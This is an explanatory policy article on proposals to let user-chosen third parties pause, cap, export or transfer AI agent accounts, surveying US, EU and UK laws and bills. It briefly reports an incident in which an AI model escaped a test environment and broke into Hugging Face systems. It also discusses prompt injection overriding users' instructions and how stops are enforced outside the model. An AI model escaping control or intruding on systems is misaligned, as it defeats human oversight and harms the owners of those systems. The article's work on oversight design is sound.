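# Mandated third-party control interfaces for AI assistants and agents

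## What is a third-party control interface for an AI agent?

A third-party control interface is a technical connection that lets someone other than the user or the AI company operate controls on the user's account with an AI assistant or agent. Assistants are conversational services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while agents buy, book, send or edit things for a user with limited supervision. One policy proposal would have regulators require providers, the companies that run these services and hold the accounts, to offer such connections in a standard form. A third party that the user chooses and the provider does not control could then pause the agent, export the user's data, limit the agent's spending and move the user to another provider.

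Suppose a retired teacher has an agent that orders her groceries, renews her insurance and books her train tickets. Last month it booked two hotels for the same night, and she noticed only when her card statement came. She wants to keep the agent but doesn't want to approve every purchase, so she hires a small firm with no ties to the agent's provider. The firm watches what the agent books and buys, limits it to £150 a purchase and £600 a month, and may stop it if something looks wrong. A week later the agent starts to order a second annual railcard. The firm pauses it at eleven at night, and in the morning she cancels the order and lets the agent carry on.

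The teacher is hypothetical, but agents do buy the wrong things. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa told 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 trips, and only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents never asked obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. The trial covered only three products and measured poor choices more than runaway spending. Still, it helps explain why more people plan to shop with AI than trust it to buy for them. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a retail federation's estimate that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend, while Wahba reports that 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them.

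Without an interface built for the purpose, the teacher's firm could get access only with her password, which would let it do everything she can do, including reading her conversations and locking her out.

### What each control changes in the account

A pause stops the agent from taking further actions until the user resumes it. Tasks in progress wait, and the user's data and settings stay in place. A pause does not undo past actions, so a hotel the agent has already paid for remains booked. Providers have already offered their own users something similar. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, VentureBeat reported that users could interrupt or pause a task and that the agent would pick up where it had left off.

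A spending limit caps what the agent may pay, per transaction or per period, and must be enforced outside the AI model. If the teacher types "never spend more than £150" into the chat, the model treats this as more text to interpret. Language models sometimes fail to separate a user's instructions from other text they read, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out, so a malicious web page might override hers. A cap in the payment system blocks a charge of £151 however the model interprets her instructions. The cap may also help her in a dispute. Consumer Reports, in *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, argues that US law could let a shopper reverse a purchase above the agreed limit if the retailer skipped a check it had agreed to make, such as confirming the amount with her.

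Export produces a usable copy of the user's data, including conversations, settings and memory, the profile of the user that an assistant builds up over time. Bendinelli (2025), in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, noted that most AI chatbots already offered an export, usually a structured file of prompts, replies, timestamps and other details. A one-off file would be little use to the teacher's firm, which needs only the record of what the agent did, continuously updated. Export is easy to underrate because it leaves the account unchanged, but a year of conversations can reveal more than a bank statement, and the user cannot take back a copy once it has been sent.

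Transfer goes further than export by moving data, settings and permissions to another provider so that the service continues there. The teacher's new agent still knows her seat preferences, can see her calendar, and may read her email but not send any. A copy of her old conversations would not give her those working connections. Transfer is therefore the only one of the four controls that can end her relationship with the provider, and the one that providers have the clearest commercial reason to dislike.

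### Who holds the controls

Providers themselves offer much of the protection now available. In November 2026 OpenAI, which reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), gave its agents a way to pay. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the process. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase she reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, but it launched with approval of every purchase. The design is careful, but the provider sets the terms, and approval depends on the user's own face or finger, with no obvious role for a third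 party such as her bank or her son.

A regulator's powers are different. For example, under a US bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission could remove an agent provider from an official register. This would affect all of the provider's customers at once, without requiring their consent.

The proposal concerns an arrangement between these two. A user permits an outside person or firm, called an authorised third party, to operate a control on her account only, until she withdraws permission. The regulator requires the provider to build the interface and honour the permission, but does not operate the control itself. Several quite different kinds of party might want to be authorised third parties.

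| Authorised third party | Why it would want access | Controls it would mainly use |
|---|---|---|
| A rival provider | To win the customer and start with her history | Export, transfer |
| A bank | To stop payments that it may later have to refund or investigate | Spending limit, pause |
| A parental-control firm | To keep a child's agent within rules that the parents set | Pause, spending limit |
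| A consumer body | To check how agents treat their users, and to help members who want to leave | Export, transfer |
| A relative or guardian | To protect someone who cannot easily supervise an agent alone | Pause, spending limit |

The parties in the table have little in common beyond the user's permission. A daughter looking after her father's account wants nothing from it for herself, but a rival provider wants to win the customer, and a bank wants to limit its own risk. Constantin reports that JPMorgan and Schwab have taken the blunter approach of blocking AI agents. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, a 2025 paper about the contest between large platforms and agent companies, warns that neither side "should be presumed to represent" users' interests. The same caution applies to any third party that can pause an agent.

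### How the permission works

The connection is an API (application programming interface), a documented set of requests that one company's software can send to another's. A control interface is an API for operating controls, with requests such as "pause this agent" or "set the monthly cap to £600".

The usual way to grant access runs as follows. The monitoring firm's app sends the teacher to the provider's own sign-in page. She signs in there, so the firm never sees her password, and the page lists what the firm is asking to do. If she agrees, the provider issues the firm an access token, a long string of characters that works as a key. The firm attaches the token to every request, and the provider checks that the token is still valid and that the request falls within its scope, meaning the list of actions it covers. The teacher's firm might hold a token whose scope covers the activity record,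 the pause and the cap, but not her conversations. (The "payment token" in ChatGPT Wallet is something else, the stand-in card number.)

Revocation withdraws the permission, and it has to take effect at every service that relied on that permission. This is simple when only the provider honours the token, because the provider refuses the next request. It is harder when the firm has passed its authority on, or when another service has stored the permission and does not check whether it is still valid.

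Engineers solved most of the technical problem of delegating account access long ago. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, cite OAuth, a widely used family of standards for granting it, as evidence that access can be narrow and revocable. They add that the standards do not determine whether a platform is legally required to accept a user's chosen representative if the platform objects. A mandate would settle that question for AI accounts.

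### Portability, interoperability and delegation

The terms portability, interoperability and delegation recur in this debate, and writers often use them loosely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, distinguishes them in a discussion of social networks. Portability means that users can move their data, for example by downloading their photographs and taking them to another service. Interoperability means that systems connect and keep working together, so that a member of a small network can comment on a friend's Facebook post without joining Facebook. Delegation means that someone else acts in the user's account, as in EFF's example of a trusted third party that goes through Facebook's privacy settings on the user's behalf.

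Export is a form of portability, while transfer also requires enough interoperability for the permissions to work in the receiving service. Pause controls and spending limits are forms of delegation. A company can meet one of these demands and refuse another. For example, Zhang and Xu observe that a platform may let users export their data while banning any automated operation of their accounts. EFF considers delegation probably the most interventionist of the three and the most likely to cause harm, partly because a company that can act for a user may see all of that user's information. Narrow permission scopes reduce that danger only if the provider offers them and users read them.

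The teacher also delegates twice. She authorizes her agent to act in her accounts with shops and railways, and she separately authorizes the monitoring firm to act in her account with the agent's provider. Most current disputes concern the agent's access to shops and other services. Amazon, for instance, stops AI agents from buying on its site, according to Constantin, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Zhang and Xu's definition of a delegation right, and the economic model they build on it, also concern an agent working inside a platform account. The proposal for control interfaces instead concerns the monitoring firm's access, which the AI company would have to provide.

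### Two reasons for a mandate

The safety argument begins with the user's frequent inability to monitor the agent and the possibility that the provider is not a neutral monitor. An agent that recommends products might favour those that earn its provider money. The Stanford HAI issue brief *Designing Loyalty* notes that no rule makes developers disclose such conflicts of interest. Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) calls assistants that really serve the platform "double agents". For AI financial products, Consumer Reports wants users to have a right to oversee and override the system's autonomous actions. Users who lack the time or skill to exercise that right might sensibly appoint someone else to do so.

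The competition argument is based on switching costs, which are what a customer loses in money, time or convenience by changing provider. These costs grow as an assistant learns about its user, because a new assistant would lack that knowledge. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents to be harder to leave than ordinary websites because they will have had years to learn about the user. They want open interoperability standards and agents that answer to users. The argument is that if people can leave easily, providers have to keep earning their business and new firms have a chance to win it.

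Officials tend to present the safety and competition reasons for these controls together. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority wants agents to have effective override mechanisms and to support data mobility, so that consumers do not get locked in. But the two reasons support different controls. A pause button does little for competition, and a transfer does little for someone whose agent is spending her money tonight. The reasons also support different rules on access. Low barriers and many authorised third parties, including rivals, are better for competition, while safety is a reason to admit only a few after careful vetting, and no particular reason to let a rival pause anyone's agent.

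Facebook's history shows how hard it is to separate privacy protection from the exclusion of competitors. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, gathered personal data through interfaces that Facebook already offered to outsiders. EFF recounts in *Privacy Without Monopoly* that Facebook then restricted outsiders' access to data while continuing to collect it for its own use. The restriction protected users but also shut out competitors. EFF argues that lawmakers can have both privacy and competition if they attach duties of consent and data minimisation to any access they require, and it judges that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks. EFF campaigns for interoperability, so this conclusion is expected. It does concede the central difficulty, which is that a mandate removes some of a company's discretion to refuse outsiders, and companies sometimes use that discretion well.

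### Three precedents

Governments have already forced established firms (incumbents) to open their systems in this way. PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, obliged banks to give licensed third parties access to customers' payment accounts. UK Open Banking made the largest British banks build a common set of interfaces for the same purpose. Number portability, to which Goodman traces the current US proposals, lets telephone customers keep their number when they change operator.

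## Which laws and bills come close to requiring one?

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom yet requires an AI provider to let a third party chosen by the user pause an agent or cap its spending. Several measures cover part of this. Some would give third parties access to a user's account, but only with the controls the user already has. Others require a company to build a control but leave that company, or the business using its system, in charge of it.

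### The AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. It had no co-sponsor and went to the Senate's commerce committee, where it appears to have stayed. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine identified four main parts in the introduced version: a right for users to delegate, a duty on platforms to interoperate, duties of care and loyalty on agents, and a register kept by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. All four were already in the June draft.

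The draft would give every user of a large online platform the right to appoint one or more "custodial user agents", software that she expressly authorises to deal with the platform for her, within a documented scope and until she revokes the authority. An agent could handle her activity there, including purchases, posts and account settings, on the same terms as she could herself. Goodman gives the example of an Amazon customer who uses her own agent instead of Alexa. The platform would have to maintain interfaces for such agents, which Davis Wright Tremaine likens to a separate "door". The draft does not cover agents that take over the user's browser and pose as her. A separate interface lets the platform know it is dealing with an agent, so it can apply security rules to the agent or refuse it access.

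The duty applies to any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Social networks, shops and personal-finance services are the expected targets, but the draft's definition of an online provider also includes companies that offer AI services. A large assistant could therefore be either the platform or the custodial user agent. ChatGPT is the custodial user agent when it shops on Amazon for the retired teacher. If she appoints a monitoring firm to look after her ChatGPT account, the firm's software is the custodial user agent and ChatGPT is the platform that must give it access.

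Warner's own account of the bill gives this second role little attention. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) describes agents acting in e-commerce, social media, online personal finance and travel booking. Still, the inclusion of AI services looks deliberate, because the draft also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to identify open protocols for making them accessible to agents. It is unclear whether the many people who use AI assistants without paying count toward the threshold, because the draft refers to "customers or subscribers" without defining a customer. ChatGPT almost certainly qualifies if they count, but otherwise the answer could differ from one assistant to the next.

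### Which of the four controls the draft reaches

The draft would give third parties access to the controls mainly through account settings. If the teacher's provider lets her pause the agent from her settings page, her monitoring firm could pause it too. The firm could also set any spending limit that the provider lets users set, and perhaps use a button that downloads her data. But the draft never names a pause, a spending limit, an export or a transfer, and a closing clause rules out giving an agent greater access than the user has. A provider that offers no monthly cap would not have to create one, and the fewer controls a provider gives its users, the less it would have to open to third parties.

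The draft covers revocation in more detail. Within 180 days of enactment, the FTC would have to set rules that give users an easy way to withdraw a delegation and promptly notify the platform. NIST would have to find or write standards for proving an agent's identity, recording its actions, communicating a revocation in real time, and putting it into effect. Goodman calls the revocation mechanism a kill switch, and it is the closest thing in the draft to a pause.

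Unlike a pause, revoking the authority of the teacher's shopping agent at a large retailer would shut it out of that retailer but leave it running everywhere else. Platforms below the threshold, such as a small hotel's booking site, would have no duty to act on the revocation. She would also have to authorise the agent again before it could carry on in the morning, whereas a pause would leave its permissions and unfinished tasks in place.

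The draft directs the FTC to set procedures for verifying requests from custodial user agents for a user's data. That assumes agents will make such requests, but the draft does not specify what data a platform must hand over, in what format or how often. The bill's full title (the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act) includes the word "transfer", and its stated purpose includes reducing switching costs. According to Warner's framework, users could freely change agents and keep their access to certain platforms. This covers the shops and networks that an agent visits. A teacher who switched agents could use the new one at the same retailer, but her old provider would not have to pass on its memory of her, her settings or her permissions.

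An earlier Warner proposal, the ACCESS Act, does deal with moving data. He introduced it in 2019 for large social media platforms, and DLA Piper (2026) regards the AI AGENT Act as a complement to it. According to PolicyRisk's *ACCESS Act of 2025*, the current version would let users direct a platform to send their data to another service or to a registered third party that manages their interactions. It would cover platforms that earn income from user data and have more than 100 million monthly US users. Together, the two bills contain many parts of a transfer right, but neither would transfer a user's working email and calendar connections to a new assistant.

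### Who could get in, and who could keep them out

The company behind a custodial user agent would have to register with the FTC before using a platform's interface. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* presents this as protection against malicious apps posing as helpful ones, and cites the quiz app through which Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook data. The FTC could accept a company's own attestation as registration, and the FTC or an approved certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the company. The draft does not specify whether access must wait for the evaluation. If companies can get access first, an untrustworthy one could be in people's accounts for months before anyone evaluated it.

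Certifiers would have to be independent, so no single platform or agent company could own one, control one or provide most of its revenue. A certified agent would be presumed to comply with its duties, though the FTC could rebut that presumption.

The registration requirement would also complicate help from family. A user who runs an agent only for herself counts as a provider of custodial user agents and must register. A daughter who ran software to watch over her father's account would be acting for someone else, so she would also have to register or hire a registered firm. The draft has no separate provision for relatives or guardians.

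A registered agent would be entitled to fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory access. The platform could limit the number and kind of requests and charge for use above those limits, but the limits and fees would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. An agent company could petition the FTC if it thought a fee was unreasonable.

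Security is the platform's main ground for refusal. The platform would have to set privacy and security standards to the extent reasonably necessary to address a threat, and file them with the FTC for publication. If it then refused an agent, it would have to report its reasons to the FTC and notify the agent's company, which would have 14 calendar days to fix the problem. The platform could keep the agent out during that time. The June draft puts the 14 in square brackets, which usually means that a figure in a draft bill is provisional. The agent's company could also appeal, and the FTC could order access if it found the refusal arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted.

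A platform could refuse access outright to an agent if its company had not registered, its user had withdrawn consent, or it had repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity. After a single serious fraud, the platform would presumably rely on its security standards to refuse access, and would then have to report and justify the refusal.

The draft also tries to prevent incumbents from technically complying while making the interface unpleasant to use. It would prohibit any change to an interface or terms of use whose purpose or substantial effect was to unreasonably deny access or undermine it. Platforms would have to give reasonable notice of changes that affect agents, and give competing agents a connection functionally equivalent to any their own assistant has. They would also have to publish documentation within 120 days of enactment, but the Act might take effect as late as a year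 after enactment, so it is unclear when this obligation would begin.

The test for interface changes is hard to apply to AI accounts. If a provider removed the pause setting for everyone, the monitoring firm would still have the same access as the teacher, which is all the delegation right guarantees, but it would lose the control she hired it to use. The FTC would have to decide whether the removal had unreasonably undermined the firm's access or was an ordinary product change.

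### Duties of loyalty and unpaid losses

Custodial user agents would owe their users duties much like those of a trustee or a lawyer. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that she could see on request. It could use her data only as the delegated service reasonably required, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. It could pass its authority to another agent only with her specific, revocable permission, and the new agent would take on the same duties. No contract or consent form could waive these duties.

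The draft's most useful contribution to the design of control interfaces is that these duties would bind the authorised third party as well as the shopping agent. A rival provider that gained access to the teacher's account could not secretly use her conversations to build a marketing profile. A monitoring firm that paused her agent to steer her to a partner's product would be in breach. The shopping agent might well be acting against her reasonable expectations if it bought a second railcard that she never asked for.

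A user would not necessarily get her money back after a breach. Users could complain to the FTC, which would enforce the Act as it enforces its rules on unfair and deceptive practices and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. But the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent companies when an authenticated agent acts without authority, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The draft would create a working group of federal agencies to consider fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents, but the group's task is to prevent harm to "businesses and the Government", a phrase that omits consumers.

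Goodman doubts that the technology can yet support some of the duties. She argues that there are no reliable records of why an agent acted as it did, and that errors in multi-agent systems can be impossible to trace to one agent. She also questions how independent the FTC would be as registrar after the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld the president's power to fire commissioners. Her technical objection weighs less against a spending limit or a pause than against the loyalty duties, because a payment system can block a payment above £150 without a record of the agent's reasons.

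### Bills written for children

Warner also sponsored a bill that specifies a live outside connection in much more detail. *Sammy's Law* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he introduced with Republican senators Jon Husted and Katie Britt on 20 March 2026, concerns children under 17 on large social media platforms. Within 180 days of enactment, a platform would have to offer real-time interfaces to safety-software firms registered with the FTC. With permission, a firm could manage the child's interactions, content and account settings as the child could, but only to protect the child from harm.

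It could also have the platform send it the child's data in a common machine-readable format, and the platform would have to allow at least one transfer an hour. The transfers would cover only what the child created or received while the permission was in effect, and each item would be available for 30 days. This is close to the live activity record that the teacher's monitoring firm needs.

Under the bill, a parent may grant the permission for a child under 13, but from 13 the child must grant it, so a parent who wants an outside firm to watch a 15-year-old's account needs the 15-year-old to agree. The platform must also show whoever granted permission a summary of the data it has passed on.

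The bill would leave encryption intact for messages that it prevents the platform from reading. The platform would have to provide a way to send each of these messages to the safety firm at the same time as to the other recipients.

In return, safety firms could not sell the data, would generally have to delete it within five days of receiving it, and could not be controlled by companies from countries that US law treats as adversaries. The drafting leaves some details unresolved. One clause gives a firm five days to delete a child's data after the permission ends, while another gives it 15 days after a parent or child revokes that permission.

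Hardly any of this would apply to AI assistants. To count as a platform, a service must let children share text, images or video with people they have met only through that service. A child talking to a chatbot shares nothing with another user, so an assistant would not count unless it added a social network.

Sammy's Law has made more progress than the AI AGENT Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 36 to 16 to send the House version to the full chamber, according to its *Full Committee Markup Recap*. The Office of Congresswoman Kim Schrier's *Congresswoman Schrier Helps Advance Key Legislation to Protect Children Online* (2026) places that vote in the first week of March. The Senate version went to the commerce committee. The House committee also approved the KIDS Act, a broader children's bill, by 28 to 24 at the same March session. The House passed an amended KIDS Act on 29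 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026), which calls its prospects uncertain because the two chambers disagree about the duty of care that platforms should owe. Like Warner's bill, any of these bills that has not become law by January would have to be reintroduced.

The CHATBOT Act, another US bill, would make AI companies build parental controls into their own chatbots, which Sammy's Law leaves out. Parents would use the company's tools on the company's terms, and no independent firm would gain a connection to the chatbot. The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (2026), introduced on 23 June, also includes parental settings for AI systems and adds independent audits.

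The CHATBOT Act would require certain controls, and the AI AGENT Act would let a registered third party operate whatever controls a user has. If both became law, a parental-control firm might be able to run an AI company's parental settings on a family's behalf, depending on how the FTC treated settings that belong to the parent's account but govern the child's.

### Europe's decision on Android

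The European Union has gone further than Congress in making a large company open up to AI services, though its requirement applies to a mobile operating system. In July 2026, after a process begun in January, the European Commission adopted a decision requiring Google to open 11 features of Android to rival AI services. The decision is based on Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that imposes special duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. The article requires gatekeepers to give other companies' services the same access to operating system features as their own services have, free of charge. The decision specifies what the article requires of Google, and is neither a fine nor a finding that Google broke the law.

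In practice, the case was about what an assistant can do on a phone. Google makes both Android and Gemini, so it can give Gemini connections to the device that a competitor's app lacks. The decision narrows Google's advantage over companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it drew security objections. Users should get a wider choice of assistants that work properly on their phones.

The decision gives ChatGPT access to Android features that Gemini uses, but it gives no one access to the assistants themselves, including the teacher's monitoring firm. If anything, it adds to the firm's work, because more assistants will be able to act on her device and each will need supervising.

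Article 6(7) might still apply to assistants one day, because it covers virtual assistants as well as operating systems, provided the Commission has designated the assistant as a gatekeeper's service. The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistant. If one were designated, the gatekeeper would have to share the features that the assistant makes available to the gatekeeper's own services. That might help a monitoring firm if the gatekeeper ran a competing monitoring service, but the article would not require the gatekeeper to create a pause or a spending limit. Goodman notes that the Act's interoperability rules have proved hard to enforce against Apple and Meta, so enforcement would also take persistence.

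### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Unlike Warner's draft, Article 14 requires suppliers to provide this control even if they would not have chosen to offer it.

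Its scope leaves out most of what consumer agents do. Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance* explains that the Act sorts systems by risk and has no separate category for agents. A system that screens job applicants is high-risk whether it is a chatbot or an agent. The high-risk list also covers areas such as education, credit scoring, policing and border control, and the Act adds AI used as a safety component in regulated products. An agent that orders groceries and books trains would not normally be high-risk.

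The AI Act makes the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, responsible for assigning competent staff to oversee it. Someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act. When a bank uses a high-risk system to assess loans, for example, the bank's employees control the stop button, and the applicant has no right to press it or to appoint anyone who can.

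The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems on its list of uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the start to 2 December 2027 at the latest for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If that happens, suppliers might not have to provide the first stop buttons under Article 14 until December 2027.

The name of one American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, suggests a similar requirement. Framework by Settra (2026) lists the bill, from Representative Ted Lieu and a co-sponsor named Moran, among those that followed a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A rule written for a laboratory that loses control of a model might not help a customer whose agent books two hotels, which is a very different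 emergency.

### The UK's unused powers

The United Kingdom has a law that could support much of the proposal without further primary legislation. Part 1 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for smart data, the government's term for extending the Open Banking approach to other sectors. Ministers may make regulations that require businesses in a sector to provide customer data to the customer or to a third party the customer authorises. The regulations may also let that third party do things for the customer that the customer could do directly. They can set up bodies to run the interfaces, decide who may be authorised, and provide for enforcement.

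Actions matter because a right to data alone would let the teacher's monitoring firm watch her agent but not stop it. A business that supplies an AI assistant to customers as a digital service looks like the sort the powers could cover. A regulation for the sector might require providers to give authorised firms a live record of the assistant's activity and let them operate the user's pause and spending settings.

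Until ministers write such a regulation, the Act imposes no duty on AI providers. Even then, the action powers, like Warner's delegation right, would cover only things the customer could already do. If a provider offers its customers no spending limit, the powers would do little to let someone else set one. Ministers would need another legal route to require a limit, or would have to rely on competition and consumer law.

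### Law against control

Of the four controls, existing law partly secures only export, through the EU's GDPR (Article 20), Digital Markets Act (Article 6(9)) and Data Act. The table shows whether each measure would let an authorised third party operate each control on an account with an AI assistant or agent.

| Measure | Status | Pause | Spending limit | Export | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
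| AI AGENT Act (US) | Bill in Senate committee | Only if users have one | Only if users have one | Possibly, if users have one | No duty |
| ACCESS Act of 2025 (US) | Bill | No | No | Yes, if the assistant counts as a covered platform | Data only, on the same condition |
| Sammy's Law (US) | Passed House committee; Senate version in committee | No | No | Children's social media data only | No |
| CHATBOT Act (US) | Bill | No, parents use the provider's own controls | No, for the same reason | No | No |
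| Android decision (EU) | Adopted July 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Law; delay to December 2027 proposed | No, the deployer's staff hold the stop button | No | No | No |
| GDPR, Digital Markets Act and Data Act (EU) | In force | No | No | In part | Some data, but not permissions |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Powers only | Possible, if users have one | Possible, if users have one | Possible | Data possible |
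| **Required of AI providers today** | | **Nothing** | **Nothing** | **Part of the user's data** | **No continuing service** |

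## How would an outside party pause an agent or cap its spending?

No law requires AI providers to accept a pause or spending limit from an outside party, so no official specification describes how either should work. The nearest model is British banking, where banks let customers cap what a licensed firm can take from their accounts and revoke the firm's access. The published rules for this settle much of the detail an AI regulator would need.

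### From the request to the halt

The retired teacher's monitoring firm sends the provider a pause request on the night her agent starts to order a second railcard. The provider's server checks the firm's access token and its scope, as it would for any request. It should also check whether it has already acted on this request, because networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a duplicate that arrived after the teacher had resumed the agent would otherwise pause it again.

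Next, the provider blocks new actions. When an agent searches for trains or sends an email, the model writes a request and ordinary code on the provider's server sends it to other software. The provider can mark the account as paused and have that code check for the mark before sending anything. The model may keep writing requests, but none of them leaves the server. The block has to cover scheduled tasks and any helper agents as well as the open conversation, or a grocery order scheduled for tomorrow will still go out.

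Actions already under way are harder to pause. The provider can hold a request it has not yet sent. Reversing a finished action, such as a paid hotel booking, depends on the hotel's cancellation terms. The difficult cases are requests that have been sent but not answered, and tasks that are half finished. Suppose the agent is moving the teacher to a later train and has cancelled her old ticket but not yet bought the new one. Stopping it immediately leaves her without a ticket, while letting it finish spends her money after someone has asked it to stop.

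A sensible default would be for the provider to cancel what the other service allows, let the rest finish, start nothing new, and list anything incomplete for the user. Providers could make exceptions for linked steps like the train tickets, but they would have to define them in advance, because a model that chose its own exceptions could classify any purchase as essential. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to halt in a "safe state", raises the same problem.

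Banks have not fully solved the problem of stopping payments already in progress. *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, from Open Banking Limited, which maintains the UK standards, explains that a customer cannot revoke a payment once the firm acting for her has initiated it. Payments in progress when she withdraws her permission may still go through, and banks differ in how they handle them. An AI mandate could improve on this by requiring each provider to publish how it handles unfinished actions.

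The agent also holds credentials for other services, such as the teacher's email, calendar and railway account. The provider can stop or resume using them immediately, which is enough if only the provider has copies. If the agent runs on her laptop, or a thief has copied a credential, the other services will keep accepting the credentials until someone tells them to stop. Revoking the credentials could prevent this, but, as with revocation under Warner's draft, the teacher would have to grant them again in the morning.

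Under a more useful arrangement at UK banks, set out in Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile*, a customer can withdraw a payment permission either through the firm that uses it or at her bank. If she goes through the firm, it has the bank delete the permission, and she must set up a new one to resume payments. If she goes to the bank, the bank refuses further payments, disables the firm's token and notifies the firm, but keeps the permission on file as cancelled. She can restore it on the same terms by proving her identity again. Withdrawal at the bank therefore works much like a pause, and connected services could treat an agent's credentials the same way.

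The provider then has to send the teacher a notice saying who paused the agent, when and why, and what the agent left unfinished. If the agent can manage her inbox, the notice should not go only to her email, because the agent might archive or delete it. A text message or phone notification is safer.

The teacher should always be able to resume the agent herself. She might also let the monitoring firm lift its own pauses, but the agent should have no way to lift a pause. Before restarting the agent, the provider needs to recheck the waiting tasks, since fares may have changed and a delivery slot may have gone.

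### Where to enforce the stop

The monitoring firm could send the agent a message telling it to stop, but a model misled by a malicious web page, the kind the firm most urgently needs to stop, might ignore it. Like a spending limit typed into the chat, the message would be more text for the model to interpret.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025 for purchases by agents, applies the same judgement to payments. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model reads. Developers must therefore treat every model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, requires deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, to do all the checking. The same reasoning applies to pausing an agent.

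There are three places outside the model where such code could enforce a stop, and each has gaps.

| Enforcement point | What a stop there prevents | What it misses | Who can operate it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | Every action that passes through them | An agent that acts from the user's own computer with saved logins | The user, as far as the provider's app allows |
| Connected service, such as a shop or email account | Anything the agent does at that service | Everything it does elsewhere | The user, usually through the service's security settings |
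| Payment account | Payments from that account, whichever agent asks for them | Emails, deletions, and bookings to pay for later | The user and the bank |

The payment account is the most dependable of these for limiting spending, since the bank can refuse a payment without the AI provider's help. But a cap there would not have prevented the teacher's duplicate hotel booking if both hotels charged on arrival. The provider's servers cover far more, and they are the only point where one request can stop the emails, bookings and purchases together, but the provider has to build the control and keep it working. A monitoring firm would reasonably want both controls, with the bank's as a backstop, but a mandate that bound only AI providers would give it just the provider's.

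### Variable recurring payments

The UK already has a spending limit of the kind the proposal describes, in a service that millions of people use. A variable recurring payment (VRP) lets a licensed payment firm make a series of payments from a customer's bank account after she approves the arrangement once. The amounts can vary, but only within limits she has agreed to.

There are two kinds of variable recurring payment (VRP). Sweeping VRPs move money between accounts belonging to the same person, for example into savings or to pay off a credit card, and the UK's nine largest banking groups must support them. Commercial VRPs pay businesses and other organisations, and depend on contracts between the banks and the payment firms.

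To set up a payment permission, called a consent, the customer and the payment firm first agree its limits. The firm may suggest figures but must let her change them. It then registers the proposed consent with her bank. The bank asks her to sign in, shows her every limit and lets her accept or reject the consent as a whole. If she accepts, the firm can submit payments without her being present.

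Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* requires every consent to set a maximum for a single payment and at least one maximum for a period, which can be a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year. The period can follow the calendar or run from the day the consent began. If it follows the calendar, the bank prorates the first allowance, so a £300 monthly limit that begins on 6 June allows £250 for the rest of June.

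The payment firm and the bank must both check the limits. The firm must not submit a payment that would break one. If it does, Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2026) requires the bank to reject it, along with any payment submitted after the customer has withdrawn access at the bank. The bank's check protects her if the firm is careless or dishonest.

Banks also have to support all six kinds of period in a single consent. Open Banking Limited explains that payment firms want a service that works at every bank, so if banks could choose how many limits to support, firms would build for the least capable bank. The same would probably happen if a mandate let AI providers choose which types of cap to support.

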